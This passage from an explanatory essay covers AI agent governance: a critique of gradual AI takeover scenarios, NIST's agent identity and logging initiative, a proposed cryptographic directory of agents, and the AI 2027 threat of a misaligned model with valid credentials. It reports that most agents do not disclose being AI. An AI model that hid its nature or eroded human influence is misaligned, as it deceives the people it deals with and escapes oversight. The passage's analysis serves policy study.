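*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual takeover scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If AI first weakened the economic and political systems that pay for it, progress might stall before people lost their influence. This loss of influence has also hardly begun in shopping, where most people still approve their own purchases. But a slow loss of influence would produce few incidents to investigate, so a lack of incidents is less reassuring than it would be for a sudden takeover.

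### Rules on identity and oversight

Governments have so far paid more attention to who is responsible for an agent than to what groups of agents might do. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agent standards. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations could identify agents, limit what they may do and log their actions, using existing methods such as OAuth where possible. NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

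Tomašev and colleagues propose much stricter rules for the markets in which agents would trade. To take part, every agent, including any created by another agent, would need a cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Current practice is far less strict. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents do not, by default, even tell the people they deal with that they are AI.

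Such a directory would make it easier to trace harm and cut off a careless or dishonest operator. It would also give whoever ran it considerable power over who may do business, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues recognise. It would help least against the threat in *AI 2027*, because a misaligned model working for a well-known company would have a valid identity.
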